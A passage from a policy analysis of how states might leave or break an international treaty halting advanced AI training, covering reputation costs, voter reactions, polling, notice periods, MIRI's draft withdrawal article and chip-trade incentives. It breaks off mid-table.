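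Taken literally, this clause would free the state from the halt when the notice period ended, which would reward it for refusing. It would be better for the refusal to trigger the penalties without releasing the state from its duties. A government that wanted to be legally free of the halt would still have to give notice and wait.

The clause would also need to allow for legitimate interruptions to inspections. The two sides had good reason to pause New START inspections during the pandemic, and a fire or security alert might close a data centre for a week. An exemption could cover a few named sites for a fixed number of days, so that no government could use it to close every site to inspectors at once, as Russia did. Visa disputes would matter less if inspectors already lived in the host country. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988 under the INF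 Treaty, and a halt treaty could station inspectors near the largest data centres before activation.

A fixed end date would give states another way to stop complying without leaving. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI run for a set period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. Under such a treaty, a government could suspend inspections near the end and wait for the period to run out, as Russia did with New START. Negotiators could prevent this by extending a party's obligations by the length of time it refused inspections.

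## Would reputation or public opinion hold a state to the halt?

A state that left or suspended a halt would be going back on a public promise. Other governments might then trust it less, and its own citizens might turn against the leader responsible. Neither reaction would depend on a clause in the treaty. Finke argues that if the parties cannot physically stop one another's AI development, a great power's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

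### What a broken promise costs

A state's reputation here means other governments' estimate of how likely it is to keep its word. When that estimate is high, partners ask for fewer inspections and penalties and concede more in return for the state's promises. After a breach, they demand more safeguards or look for another partner. The harm to the state is roughly how much its terms worsen, multiplied by how much it still wants from future agreements.

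The law professor Andrew Guzman set out the case for this restraint most fully in *How International Law Works* (2008), arguing that reputation helps explain why states keep promises that nobody can enforce. In his account, a breach damages a state's reputation more when the duty was clear, other states know about the breach and the offender has no good excuse. A secret training run would therefore not harm a state's reputation unless somebody discovered it. In a 2002 article, however, Guzman wrote that international law has the least influence where the stakes are highest, and he gave arms agreements as an example.

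George Downs and Michael Jones argued in the same year that a state has several reputations, each specific to a kind of agreement. If a state breaks an environmental treaty because compliance has become expensive, its trading partners learn little about whether it will keep a trade deal. On this view, a government that left an AI halt would struggle to reach another arms or AI agreement but could still sign trade deals much as before.

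Rachel Brewster, another law professor, argued in 2009 that reputations attach largely to governments and fade when governments change. A president who left the halt in the last year of a term would be out of office before most of the damage to reputation occurred, and the next president could ask for a fresh start.

### What states have lost by leaving

Schmidt's study of treaty withdrawals makes it possible to check these claims. For each of his 222 initial exits, he compared the states left behind in the treaty with similar states that did not belong to it. He matched them on trade, power, level of democracy and their record of joining treaties with the departing state over the previous four years. He then counted how many treaties each of them ratified that the departing state already belonged to. The effect of an exit is:

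(members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In Schmidt's illustration, members go from 1.5 such treaties each to 0.5, a drop of 1, and non-members go from 1 to 0.5, a drop of 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the difference between the two, a drop of 0.5.

After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it over seven years than they otherwise would have. The yearly reduction ranged from 5.3% one year after the exit to 9.8% after four years. For an average treaty, which has about 25 members, this meant about 29 fewer ratifications in total, out of an expected 368. Non-members did not change their behaviour.

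None of the three theories fits these results neatly. Guzman's theory implies that non-members should also have become warier, since a withdrawal is public. Schmidt thinks governments react mainly to promises broken to them. Contrary to what Downs and Jones would predict, exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, although this effect was smaller when Schmidt excluded treaties that covered both kinds of subject. The damage persisted when the departing state changed its leader, which counts against Brewster's theory.

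Schmidt finds that non-members do not react to an exit, but this would matter little for a halt, because the countries whose cooperation a great power values most would probably be members. He also finds larger effects when a major power leaves, when the treaty has many members and when the exit attracts more attention. A great power's exit from an AI halt would meet all three conditions. But only nine of the exits he studied were from security treaties.

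Even so, 7.9% is a small penalty. In the earlier example, the gain from racing was 100, and a government that put the added risk at 8% needed an exit cost of 20 to keep it in the halt. For a 7.9% loss of new agreements to supply all of that, the agreements the government would otherwise sign over seven years would have to be worth about 253, or two and a half times the gain from racing. A count of treaties is a crude measure of value, and the lost ones might be the most important. But the penalty would have to be several times larger than the average to matter much to a government that expected a large gain.

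France's withdrawal from NATO's military arrangements in 1966 shows how partners can react. President Lyndon Johnson told American officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still pushed to punish France by demanding greater concessions. When President de Gaulle said American troops must leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. The Soviet ambassador said his country would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until de Gaulle died in 1970, and their cooperation had recovered by 1972. The case fits Brewster's account better than the overall data do, and Schmidt suspects it is unusual.

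Partners may also carry on without the state that left. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the UN's climate framework. Germany's environment minister responded that the United States was alone in its position and that other countries had already formed new alliances on carbon markets and fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*. The United States loses influence over those arrangements, but that loss matters little to a government that doesn't want them.

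Nearly all the exits Schmidt examined followed the treaty's own procedure. A state that gives proper notice can claim to have kept the rules, so a lawful withdrawal would probably damage its reputation less than being caught in a breach. A government worried about its reputation might therefore leave a halt openly, if it thought it could wait out the notice period.

### Would voters punish the leader?

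The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory of audience costs its standard form in 1994. In his model, two governments are in a public dispute, and each can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Escalation, such as moving troops to a border, increases the political damage a leader would suffer at home for backing down later. A leader who does not intend to fight will avoid increasing that damage, so escalation is evidence of resolve. Fearon argued that democratic leaders can increase it faster and that other governments therefore have more reason to believe them.

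A president who promised on television to keep an AI halt would be using the same mechanism. China would have more reason to believe the promise if the president would lose the next election for breaking it.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters impose such a cost. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in the other the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion had the same outcome in both versions, but 49% of respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33% for the one who stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points. It was larger when the president escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear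 among politically active citizens.

Trager and Vavreck object in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz showed these costs exist but did not compare them with the political cost of going to war. Sixteen points would be a serious loss for most presidents, but a president who thought voters would punish a defeat by China even more heavily would still break the promise.

In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied actual crises and found that leaders avoid commitments clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy works than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. A treaty partly addresses this problem because its duties are public and in writing. But governments could still agree on a vague trigger for the halt, such as "unacceptable risk", and later deny that they had promised to stop under the circumstances.

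### Experiments closer to a halt

The president in Tomz's experiment failed to carry out a threat to act, whereas a government that left a halt would break a promise not to act. Jack Levy and colleagues reasoned that voters who dislike inconsistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. They tested this in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* and found that voters did punish such a leader, but less than one who backed down from a threat. A president who restarted AI training would look more like the leader who sent troops, so Tomz's 16 points may be too high an estimate for a halt.

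*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012) tested whether people care more about keeping international agreements or about the policy itself. In its experiment on trade, a broken agreement mainly bothered people without strong views on trade. Those who already favoured or opposed protection mostly judged the leader by the policy. This is discouraging for a halt, because by the time an official body had announced that a model was close to loss of control, many voters would have strong views about AI, and fewer of them would judge a leader by the treaty alone.

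Leaders can also give the public a reason for reversing course. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president who backs down from a threat loses less support if he says that new information has changed the situation. A government leaving a halt would almost certainly say that its intelligence agencies had discovered foreign cheating. The claim might be true, but voters could not check it.

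Not every study finds a clear effect, and Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the experimental results as "somewhat mixed". None of these experiments tested a halt on AI. Answering a survey question also has no consequences for the respondent, while a real halt might affect jobs and savings.

A conditional halt has a further weakness, because years may pass between the promise and activation, and a different leader may be in office by then. The experiments are about a leader who breaks his own word. The new leader might have opposed the treaty from the start and won an election partly by promising to leave it, so staying in would mean breaking a promise to voters.

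### Leaders who do not face elections

Audience costs are harder to rely on in China. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded. If a Chinese military laboratory secretly broke the halt, the domestic press would not report it.

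Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that senior officials can punish an authoritarian leader for backing down from a threat if they are able to coordinate against him, which is often possible in a one-party state but much less likely under a personal dictatorship. Her argument is less reassuring about China if power there is concentrated in Xi Jinping, as many observers believe. It also concerns threats rather than agreements, and party elites who would resent a retreat from a foreign rival might welcome a decision to resume building AI.

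In a survey experiment published in 2018, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston presented Chinese citizens with a scenario in which their government threatened force in a confrontation over disputed islands and then backed down. Respondents disapproved, but they disapproved less when the government gave a suitable justification, such as China's peaceful character or the economic cost of a war. The Chinese public does seem to penalize its government somewhat for backing down, but the government has more control over which explanation people hear.

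An American president would have trouble hiding a large training project, because hundreds of engineers would know about it and some might speak out. In September 2026, several current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly accused the industry of gambling with people's lives or warned that AI might kill everyone. The Chinese government could expect more silence from its engineers. If American leaders believed that public opinion bound them but not their rivals, they might value a Chinese promise less and be more reluctant to make one themselves.

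### What the polls show

Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI. In an October poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

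Many also support a halt when pollsters propose one:

- In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.
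- Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause.
- Over half of American voters opposed companies' building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

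Other polls found less support for stopping AI development. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow it but not stop it.

Much of this difference may come from the alternative that respondents have in mind. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, who chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but the same ban lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%.

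A government that wanted to leave a halt would probably promise a national programme with strict safety rules rather than propose a reckless race. That promise is close to the option that beat the ban by three to one. Voters might answer differently if officials found that a model was close to loss of control, especially if the finding showed that existing safety standards had failed. But a general preference for a ban over no regulation would not stop a president from promising such a programme.

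### Support for staying in while a rival races

In two polls, most voters were willing to accept some risk of falling behind China on AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. However, "careful" development is much easier to support than a complete stop.

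In an earlier survey by Swartz's firm, Change Research, a majority of voters also supported keeping the lead in AI and slowing China's progress. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, slightly fewer than half of Americans said competing with China was extremely or very important for the government, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control. In a Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (quoted in Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

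In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share of Americans who wanted AI development to go as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after they considered that China might become the world leader. Half still preferred limits. If support for the Data for Progress proposal fell by the same 14 points, it would drop from 68% to 54%, still a majority. But news that China had left a halt and restarted its data centres would probably change more minds than the mere possibility of a Chinese lead did.

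The same poll found that only 4% of Americans had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. So the public might believe an unproven accusation of cheating, and it would be receptive to a president who wanted to leave.

Public support for a halt does not show support for staying in after another state leaves, because people who favour a halt may be picturing a world in which everyone stops. A pollster could test for that support by telling respondents that a halt is in force and that China has resumed training, then asking whether the United States should stay in, leave, or stay in while imposing sanctions.

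Finke notes that polling on limits to AI is sparse in most countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, on a related subject, military AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use. The survey did not ask about superintelligence, and the correlation does not show why these people supported military use. They may have thought dangerous technology is safer in their own army's hands than in an enemy's. If so, the alarm that prompts a halt could also increase public support for exempting the military from it.

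### When survival is at stake

The more a state will need other countries later, the more a loss of reputation matters. Finke says reputation would be especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI kept gaining from trade with each other, but considers it uncertain that they would. A country whose AI could design and run most of its industry might need few imports or allies. If it still depended on foreign minerals, machinery and customers, worse trade terms would hurt it. It would certainly depend on them during the months before the new AI was ready, so its partners would have more influence if they reacted at once than if they waited.

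For this reason, a government that expects a decisive lead will give its reputation less weight, while one that thinks racing could kill everyone has reason enough to stay regardless of its reputation. The next table uses invented numbers and treats reputation as the only cost of exit.

| What the government believes | Gain from racing | Expected loss from added risk | Cost to reputation | Decision |
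|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead would be decisive and the danger is modest | 200 | 50 | 5 | Leaves |
| A lead would be useful and the danger is serious | 80 | 65 | 20 | Stays, but would leave without the cost to reputation |
| A lead would be decisive but racing could kill everyone | 200 | 300 | 5 | Stays, with or without the cost to reputation |

Reputation changes the decision only in the middle row, where the government is close to indifferent and expects to need partners afterwards.

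Roussel and colleagues' formulas indicate how narrow that middle could be. Suppose two equal states are both pausing, and the loss of reputation from leaving would equal 5% of the value of a safe victory. That loss would keep a state in the halt only if its government thought a catastrophe would be between about 1.2 and 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Below that range, the state would gain more from racing than it would lose in reputation, and above it the government would stay anyway. If the loss were 10%, the range would start at about 0.8.

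Reputation would also restrain a state less if a rival had already broken the halt. NATO governments supported the American exit from the INF Treaty because they blamed Russia, and partners would probably forgive a state for following another out of an AI halt.

A reputation for keeping agreements may matter more for persuading a rival to stay. A government with only a moderate fear of catastrophe will keep pausing only if it is confident that the other side is pausing too. A reliable partner could give it that confidence even where the fear of losing trade would not deter anyone from leaving. The American withdrawals from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties would count against the United States here, whatever their legal merits, and a Chinese government that expected another withdrawal might restart training first.

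Before the halt took effect, states could start to build trust by admitting inspectors promptly and reporting their own mistakes. But this would be weak evidence of how they would behave once they had to give something up to comply.

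## Which treaty terms would make leaving costlier?

Reputation would probably change a government's decision only if the choice between staying and leaving was close, so a stronger deterrent would have to come from the treaty itself. Two published proposals for an AI agreement discuss withdrawal in detail. One makes leaving slow and extremely costly, and the other makes it fairly quick.

### MIRI's Article XV

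*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's complete draft treaty. It was published in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. The treaty would stop the advance of AI as soon as it took effect, with no further condition to meet. It bans the largest training runs and requires states to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored data centres. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body does the monitoring.

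Article XV sets the terms for leaving:

- The agreement has unlimited duration.
- A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.
- It must give the technical body 12 months' notice.
- During those 12 months, it must help the technical body and the council certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment over to control that the council approves, or make them permanently unusable.
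- After it leaves, the other parties may still act against it if it tries to build ASI.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up hardware goes beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. It also reverses the usual incentive. A member may keep running existing models in its monitored data centres, but a state that left lawfully would lose the data centres as well, so no government could gain by following this procedure.

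A government that wanted to resume training would be unlikely to comply with a duty to give up its chips first. An American president who had decided that the country needed better AI for its defence would not scrap the chips or send them somewhere that China had approved. The duty is more useful as an early warning. If a state has given notice and its chips are still running three months later, the other parties know that it intends to resume training.

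The draft has some gaps that negotiators could close:

- Article XV does not say that withdrawal depends on the certification. A state that kept its chips could argue that it was out of the treaty after 12 months anyway, with one unremedied breach behind it. The text could say that a withdrawal takes effect only once the technical body has certified it.
- The United States and China would each keep their vote on the council while leaving, so either could block approval of every place to which its own chips might go. A departing state should lose that vote when it gives notice.
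- The clause omits the NPT's requirement to state the reasons for withdrawal. Including it would cost nothing and would give the other parties something to answer.

### Four months or twelve?

Finke proposes a much shorter agreement of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

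| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Hardware | The state must remove or disable it before leaving | No special duty |
| If no outsider could catch up | Same terms | No withdrawal clause |

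A fixed five-year term may make governments more willing to sign, but a state that wanted to resume training could leave without penalty when the term ended by refusing to extend the agreement. Finke accepts that developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last part of the term preparing for that.

Finke's four-month notice period protects a departing state from an outsider that starts building a frontier data centre. The fastest such construction so far took four months, so a signatory that gave notice when the outsider began to build would be free to train at about the time the outsider was ready. Under MIRI's 12-month period, which protects the remaining parties from the departing state, that signatory would have to wait another eight months while the outsider trained.

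Finke's number depends on how quickly companies can build data centres. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre, a much larger facility, would take 12 months. Finke also notes that construction could become faster, and that the calculation assumes the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up.

Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so nearly three-quarters required longer. Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tend to be longer where states have a strong incentive to break the agreement, as they would in a halt.

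The 12-month notice period in MIRI's withdrawal article is ordinary. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, collected 619 environmental treaties from 1994 to 2014. About 34% required exactly 12 months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and only about 2% required more. The rest set no notice period. The article's unusual term is the duty to give up hardware.

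Finke's case for having no withdrawal clause relies partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That precedent is odd because the treaty let any member end it with two years' notice, as Japan did. The stronger argument is that if no outsider can catch up, a state has one less honest reason to leave, though cheating by a fellow member could still give it another.

### If training resumes on the first day of notice

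Gan's model roughly estimates how much warning each notice period provides. Suppose the follower gives notice 12 months into a halt and the leader stays where it is. If the follower begins training at once, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits, it starts later but with more computing power. The figures for three and four months are interpolated from Gan's results.

| Notice period | Time until it catches up if it waits | Time until it catches up if it trains from the first day |
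|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 10.8 months | 8.6 months |
| 4 months | About 11.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 12 months | 17.7 months | 8.6 months |

Twelve months' notice adds only about nine months of warning, because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. MIRI's proposed duty to dismantle clusters would prevent that growth if the follower obeyed it. The length of the notice period makes no difference if a state ignores it. A leader that resumed training on the first day would give its rivals no warning, because it would start to pull further ahead immediately.

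Training during the notice period would be a material breach, so the other parties could suspend their own duties and impose whatever penalties the treaty provides. But under an ordinary withdrawal clause, the offender would still be legally free of the treaty when the period ended.

Negotiators could specify that a day counts toward a state's withdrawal notice period only if inspectors confirm that the state is complying. If the state started a forbidden training run or shut the inspectors out, the count would return to zero. A state that began forbidden training on the first day and kept going would never complete its withdrawal. This rule would not stop the training, but the government could not claim that it had left by the rules.

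### Barring exit after activation

A treaty can also forbid withdrawal for a fixed time, as several environmental agreements have. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement barred states from giving notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred it for the first four.

The American exit from the Paris Agreement shows how such a bar works. President Trump announced it in June 2017 but could not give notice until November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. President Biden brought the United States back in February 2021, so it was formally absent for less than four months. But Trump had said when he announced the exit that the country would stop implementing the agreement that day. The bar delayed the legal exit and made it easy to reverse, but it did not hold the government to its climate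 policy.

Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that a state leaving the UN's framework convention on climate change also leaves the Paris Agreement. The convention had been in force since 1994, so its three-year bar on withdrawal had long expired, and the United States could have used this shortcut to leave both treaties within a year. If governments attached an AI halt to a broader AI treaty, they would need to make sure that leaving the broader treaty did not also release a state from the halt.

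In a conditional halt, the bar on withdrawal should start when the halt is activated instead of when the treaty enters into force. It should also cover withdrawal notices that have not yet taken effect by then, or governments could escape the halt by giving notice early.

The length of the bar on withdrawal is harder to choose. In Gan's baseline, the two states can sustain a pause for 18.9 months, so a bar of about 18 months would fit. A much longer one would still forbid exit after the parties could no longer deter cheating, and would probably lead to breaches or suspensions, as the landmine treaty's wartime bar did with Ukraine. But Gan's estimate changes so much with its assumptions that 18 months is little more than a starting point for negotiation.

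### Making the notice depend on the reason

An independent panel could review a state's reasons for leaving and decide how soon it may leave, without taking away its sovereign right to do so. Such reviews are usually meant to decide whether a state may leave at all, which great powers would not accept. If the panel confirmed that an outsider was building a rival data centre or that another party had cheated, the state could leave after four months, as Finke recommends. If the panel rejected the reason or could not confirm it, the state would have to wait the full 12 months.

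O'Keefe makes a general argument for arrangements like this in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*. People who write an agreement before advanced AI exists cannot list everything that might happen afterwards, so O'Keefe concludes that the agreement may stay stable only if the parties agree in advance to be bound by some decisions made later, with better information. Methods include expert determination, standing dispute boards and arbitration. The parties can limit the decision-makers' freedom by fixing the standard they must apply, which for a halt might be "credible evidence that a non-party will be able to exceed the training limit within six months".

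The panel would have to work quickly, perhaps within 30 days, and judge evidence that intelligence agencies may not want to share. MIRI's Executive Council could not serve as the panel because the departing state might hold a veto there. Experts from countries with no frontier AI company would be more suitable, although both great powers would put heavy pressure on those countries.

If the problem is a state outside the treaty, the parties may not need to leave. They could raise the training limit together, just enough to stay ahead of that state. The naval powers included a clause for raising limits in their 1936 treaty and used it two years later without anyone having to withdraw.

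### Duties that outlast membership

Some treaties continue to bind a state long after it withdraws. Helfer notes that investment treaties commonly protect existing foreign investors for another 10 to 20 years. Huikuri and Shim (2025) report in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* that the length of the commitment varies considerably even among investment treaties, so negotiators evidently bargain over it.

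The Energy Charter Treaty has such a clause, which protects foreign investment in energy for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy's withdrawal took effect in 2016. A British oil company sued Italy the following year, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded the company about €190 million, though another panel annulled the award in 2025.

These clauses have force because investors can bring a claim themselves and pursue a state's commercial property in foreign courts. Nobody could enforce a duty to admit inspectors this way. A government that had left a halt to build ASI would be very unlikely to keep its data centres open to foreign inspectors just because the treaty still required it.

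A state that left the treaty might still keep lighter duties that serve its own interests. The treaty could require a former member to protect the weights of the model that triggered the halt, not to publish them, and to keep its chips away from other non-members. Even a government determined to race would have reason to do all three, since it would not want its rivals or a terrorist group to obtain the model. Such duties would do more to limit the damage from an exit than to deter one.

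### Chips and trade for members only

Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives to join. A state that left would lose both. Chips are the obvious benefit to control, because few companies can make them. As MIRI's *Summary* points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the machines for making them come only from the Dutch company ASML. The draft agreement would require the technical body to approve every sale of advanced chips, so the parties could stop deliveries to a state on the day it gave notice of withdrawal.

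Cutting off a state's supply of new chips would have a gradual effect. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the state would have half as much as it otherwise would after six months and a quarter as much after a year. That would badly hurt a government planning a long programme, but it would do much less to stop one that already had enough chips to rush to finish in a few months.

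Rewarding a state with chips also gives it more to train with if it leaves. If China joined a halt partly because the United States lifted its export controls and let China buy advanced chips for running existing models, China would have more to lose by leaving, but it would also have more chips for training afterwards. Benefits that a state uses up as it receives them avoid this problem, such as computing services from data centres abroad, spare parts and technical support, or an annual share of the revenue from permitted AI.

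The Montreal Protocol is the usual model for limiting trade with outsiders. It bans members from importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, so companies lost customers if their governments stayed out. The protocol has gained 151 parties since it took effect in 1989, and Finke reports that none has left. A treaty on Atlantic tuna had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Its members restricted imports of tuna from ships registered in non-member countries, and the shipowners pressed countries such as Belize, Honduras and Panama to join.

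*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* looked for this pattern in 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. Treaties with more trade restrictions gained more members after they took effect, and their members amended them more often. The study did not examine withdrawals, but a company that wants its government to join a treaty so the company can keep its customers should also want the government to stay in. The evidence on the Montreal Protocol is disputed, and the study cites earlier work that doubts whether the protocol's trade limits made joining more attractive.

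Chemical companies also developed profitable substitutes, and by the early 1990s some that had opposed the protocol were lobbying to strengthen it. A halt on AI training would have weaker commercial support. Companies that sell services based on existing models might come to support a rule that kept better models off the market, but the leading developers would still want to build them.

A halt treaty could ban the import of AI services that use a model trained in breach of the limits. Customs officers could not enforce such a ban on goods designed with a forbidden model, because a medicine or an engine designed that way looks like any other. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem in the 1990s with products made using the banned chemicals but not containing them, and decided that an import ban was not feasible.

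Trade limits are much easier to impose on Belize than on the United States. If the United States left a halt, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have to stop supplying their most powerful protector, and TSMC would lose its largest customers. China would be easier to cut off from chips, but it could retaliate by withholding minerals and manufactured goods. The treaty could make the cut-off automatic, as the snapback did with sanctions on Iran, but a few vulnerable governments would still have to carry it out.

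### Entrenching the halt in domestic law

A state could make exit harder for its own leaders by requiring parliament to approve it. Helfer cites Estonia and Moldova among the countries whose constitutions require this. In South Africa, a court ruled in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its withdrawal notice two weeks later.

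In the United States, the president's power to withdraw from treaties without Congress is much stronger in practice. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the government gave notice under the Open Skies Treaty, but the Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. Congress went further for NATO in 2023, barring a president from leaving without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has yet ruled on that law.

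In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to end important treaties, but it follows the Communist Party's leadership. Requiring legislative approval for withdrawal on both sides would therefore bind an American president more than a Chinese one, and senators would notice that imbalance.

Other states might not be able to rely on such a law either. Under the Vienna Convention, a withdrawal notice signed by a head of state is normally valid abroad even if it is unlawful at home. The treaty could solve this by requiring each notice to include proof that the legislature had approved it. The vote would take time and force the government to defend its reasons in public, but it would be a weak barrier once opinion had turned against the treaty. Estonia's parliament voted overwhelmingly to leave the landmine treaty in 2025.

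### Would states still sign?

The main objection to all these terms is that governments consider the exit clause before they sign, and if leaving looks ruinous, a cautious government may refuse to join or agree only to weak limits. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares negotiating an exit clause to discussing divorce before a wedding. An easy exit works like insurance, because a state can promise more if it knows it can leave when the commitment turns out badly.

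There is some evidence for this. Peacock and colleagues studied which environmental treaties governments signed between 2004 and 2014. Compared with treaties that required 12 months' notice:

- The odds that a state would sign were about 43% lower if the treaty set no notice period, which may mean that it had no exit clause.
- The odds were more than ten times higher if the treaty required over 12 months.

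The first result suggests that governments like to know how they can leave. The second suggests that they also value a notice period that stops others from leaving suddenly. But the second result is weak evidence, because it depends on about a dozen treaties and the opposite held from 1994 to 2004, when longer notice went with fewer signatures.

The same study found that the odds of signing were about 85% lower for treaties that allowed sanctions against members that broke the rules or let the parties revoke the treaty. This can be reconciled with the study of trade provisions, because sanctions for non-compliance threaten states that join, whereas restrictions on trade with non-members threaten states that stay out. Negotiators who want both a large membership and a strong deterrent to leaving should therefore prefer losses that fall on states outside the treaty. Access to the chip supply,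 for example, would give a government a reason to join and later a reason to stay.

These studies count signatures, so they do not show that an exit clause leads states to accept deeper commitments. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* presents a formal model that suggests the reverse. In the model, uncertainty about future domestic policy makes cooperation attractive but also creates the chance that a country will renege. When the degree of cooperation affects how likely a country is to leave, the possibility of exit makes less cooperation worthwhile at the start. It is still never best in the model to remove every chance of exit, so a halt that nobody could ever leave would probably have to demand too little.

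Smaller states also have reason to want a way out, because powerful states might abuse the treaty's decision-making body. *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry* (Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock, 2021) argues that powerful states find it hard to promise convincingly that they won't, and that flexible terms can help manage this uncertainty. MIRI's draft has this problem because the United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, and a country like Brazil or India would have to accept the change or scrap its large data centres when it withdrew.

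The two great powers could accept stricter exit terms between themselves and offer easier ones to everyone else. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* observes that agreements among many states are already more likely to have low exit costs than agreements between two. One risk is that a middle-sized member with easy terms could become the outsider Finke worries about.

### Easy before activation, hard after it

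Heavy penalties for leaving can deter states from signing, but a conditional halt can reduce this problem by imposing them only after it is activated. Before then, a state could leave with 12 months' notice. Afterwards, the treaty would bar withdrawal, and a state that left anyway would lose chips and trade.

Suppose a government values the treaty at 10 and sees a 30% chance that it will want to leave before activation and a 10% chance afterwards. If leaving always costs 50, the expected exit cost is 20, so the government refuses to sign. If leaving costs 50 only after activation, the expected cost is 5, so it signs. A government that thinks the treaty will never be activated should object even less, but it would still face the full cost if activation occurred.

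The weakness is that governments may hurry to leave while it is still easy. The notice period can limit this. Suppose the treaty requires a year's notice and bars withdrawal for 18 months after activation, including for states whose notice is still running. If the testers declare the trigger in June 2030, a government that gave notice in May 2029 has already left, but one that gave notice in July 2029 must stay until December 2031. To escape the halt, a government would have to foresee it more than a year ahead, which is difficult at AI's current pace. Everyone else would also see from a sudden series of withdrawal notices that some governments expected the trigger soon.

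### Open exit or secret breach?

A high exit cost may also lead a government to cheat instead of leaving. An exit clause gives states a "lawful, public mechanism" for ending their duties (Helfer, quoted in Opinio Juris, *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations*, 2005). Other parties can respond to a public exit, but they can't respond to secret training until they find it.

An example with invented numbers shows when this danger arises. Suppose a government would gain 30, minus the exit cost, from leaving openly. It would gain 50 from training in secret if nobody noticed, and lose 40 if somebody did.

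| Exit cost | Chance of detection | Value of leaving openly | Value of training in secret | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
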